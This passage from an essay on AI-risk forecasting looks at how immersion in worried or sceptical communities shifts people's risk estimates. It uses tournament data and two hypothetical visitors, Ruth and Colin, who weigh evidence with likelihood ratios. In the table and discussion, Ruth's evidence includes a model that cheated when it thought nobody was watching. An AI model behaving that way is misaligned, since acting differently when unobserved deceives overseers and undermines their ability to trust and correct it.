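This is only weak evidence about deeper immersion. Nobody moved house or changed jobs, and every participant had ten allies in the study. Someone living in a shared house would reach 80 waking hours in less than a week. The researchers also chose people with firm views and careful reasoning, who may be unusually hard to recruit or teach.

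We also can't conclude that both groups were right to keep their views. After eight weeks of argument, the concerned group's median risk estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics', so at least one group was probably still misjudging the evidence.

The two groups disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. They thought humanity would die out only if a long series of things went wrong, whereas the concerned participants thought its survival required many things to go right and that past technologies were a poor guide to AI. The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30 per cent.

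Each group also trusted people like its own members. Of the short-term questions the researchers tested, the sceptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters had become more worried by 2030. The concerned group's second most informative question was whether alignment researchers had changed their minds, from which the median sceptic expected to learn nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but if the members of a group all wait for one another to change their minds, they may be slow to respond when new evidence does appear.

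Scientists who work with their opponents seem to change their minds more often than the AI forecasters did. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34 per cent reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. But scientists can run a study together and look at the result, whereas most of the questions the forecasters had chosen wouldn't have answers until 2030.

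### What happened after the tournament

By September 2025, 38 of the original tournament's questions had answers, including several about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more badly. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7 per cent probability to the results that AI achieved on four tests, compared with the specialists' 24.6 per cent. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent.

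This supports the concerned camp's view of how fast AI would improve, but it is much weaker support for the view that AI will kill people. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a larger panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 and did so again nine months later, using a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, slightly above where the experts had started, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The public's average changed by only 0.07.

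These people had not been immersed in the concerned camp, but they had lived through nine months in which AI kept improving, and many of them follow it closely. The scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad, and about 70 per cent of the superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States overall. Still, the survey shows that informed people's opinions about AI can shift in less than a year without immersion, so a visitor's opinions may change during her stay for reasons other than her hosts' influence.

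### Two invented visitors

Outsiders can rarely tell what changed the mind of someone who entered a rival camp, because few people write down their reasons one at a time. Liam Robins, a student, came close to doing so in a recorded debate, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. He put a number on each reason why AI might not cause a catastrophe, such as the chance that greater intelligence would make it morally good. During the conversation, his overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 3 to 8 per cent, which multiplied the odds by about 2.8. Viewers can better judge whether this was "rationality in action", as the programme's description calls it, by looking at which of his numbers changed and why.

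Ruth, a hypothetical statistician, thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. She spends three months on a fellowship with researchers who are worried about AI risk, shares a house with eleven of them, and leaves at 25 per cent. Her odds have risen from 1:19 to 1:3, a factor of about 6.3. Colin, a hypothetical economist, starts at 30 per cent. After three months in a new job at a software company where people treat the idea as a joke, he is at 8 per cent. His odds have fallen by a factor of about 4.9.

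Each of them then lists what they learned and gives each item a likelihood ratio, with numbers above 1 favouring catastrophe.

| | Ruth | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress during the three months | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| What they saw at work | 1.6 (a model cheated when it thought nobody was watching) | 0.6 (hospitals took a year to install a simple AI tool) |
| New arguments, after hearing the best replies | 1.1 | 0.7 |
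| Everyone around them agreed | 1 | 1 |
| All of these multiplied together | 2.6 | 0.63 |
| Credence this supports | 12% | 21% |

Ruth and Colin have both learned something, but both have moved much further than their lists justify. Ruth's odds rose by a factor of 2.4 beyond what her list supports, and Colin's fell by a factor of 3.1 beyond what his supports. Unless they left something off their lists, the people around them probably account for much of the excess.

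The first row is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose that during those months a company released a model that could do research that neither of them had expected from AI for another two years. The release would have happened wherever they were living. A friend of Ruth's who also started at 5 per cent, but stayed at home, rose to about 7 per cent, as a ratio of 1.5 supports. If Ruth decided that living in the house had brainwashed her and went back to 5 per cent, she would be ignoring real evidence.

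But the people around you can affect how much weight you give the news. Ruth first gave the new model a ratio of 3, because everyone at dinner that night had been frightened. Colin left it off his list until she mentioned it, because his colleagues had called it marketing. They can reasonably disagree a little about what it shows, since they know different things about AI. But a large disagreement suggests that at least one of them has adopted other people's reaction.

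News can also count against the camp a person has joined. According to the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and his colleagues reported that progress was about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted in *AI 2027*. By their estimate, AI's boost to the speed of AI research was only 17 per cent of what they had expected by then. A visitor who was living with the concerned camp at the time and relied on that forecast should have become somewhat less worried.

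Ruth and Colin give other people's agreement a ratio of 1 because of how those people were selected. The fellowship accepted only applicants who were already worried about AI risk, and Colin's company would have hired few worried people. If three of Ruth's housemates had arrived as sceptics and could say which experiment changed their minds, their agreement would count for more, though she should then avoid counting the experiment again as separate evidence.

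Someone from the concerned camp might object that 1.1 is too low for the arguments Ruth heard. If she raised it to 2, her list would support 20 per cent, still short of 25. To justify 8 per cent, Colin would have to give his new arguments a ratio of about 0.23. He may also have given too much weight to the hospitals' delays. These are good evidence of how slowly businesses adopt AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but much weaker evidence about whether a company could build a dangerous system in its own data centre.

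Ruth and Colin should next consider what they would lose by changing their minds back. Ruth's hosts have offered her a grant and a permanent room. Colin has been promised shares if he stays for four years, and he has started making jokes about people who fear AI. Suppose they spend two months away from these people and learn nothing new. If the time away lowers Ruth's estimate to about 12 per cent and raises Colin's to about 21, their lists were probably about right.

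Both cases treat a person's opinion as a single number, which may be too precise. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that the main problem with AI risk is ignorance, not chance. In its example, someone knows that one side of a die has a star and that three others might, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. Ruth's initial opinion might likewise have been "somewhere between 1 and 30 per cent". In that case 25 per cent was always within her range, and she may have changed her mind less than she thinks. But a range that wide could also hide a large change in her opinion, so she needs a record of her reasons as well as her numbers.

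Ruth and Colin could also swap lists, with the ratios removed. If Colin thinks the cheating model deserves a ratio of 1.4, he should add it to his own list and ask himself why nobody at work told him about it. Ruth can do the same with the hospitals.
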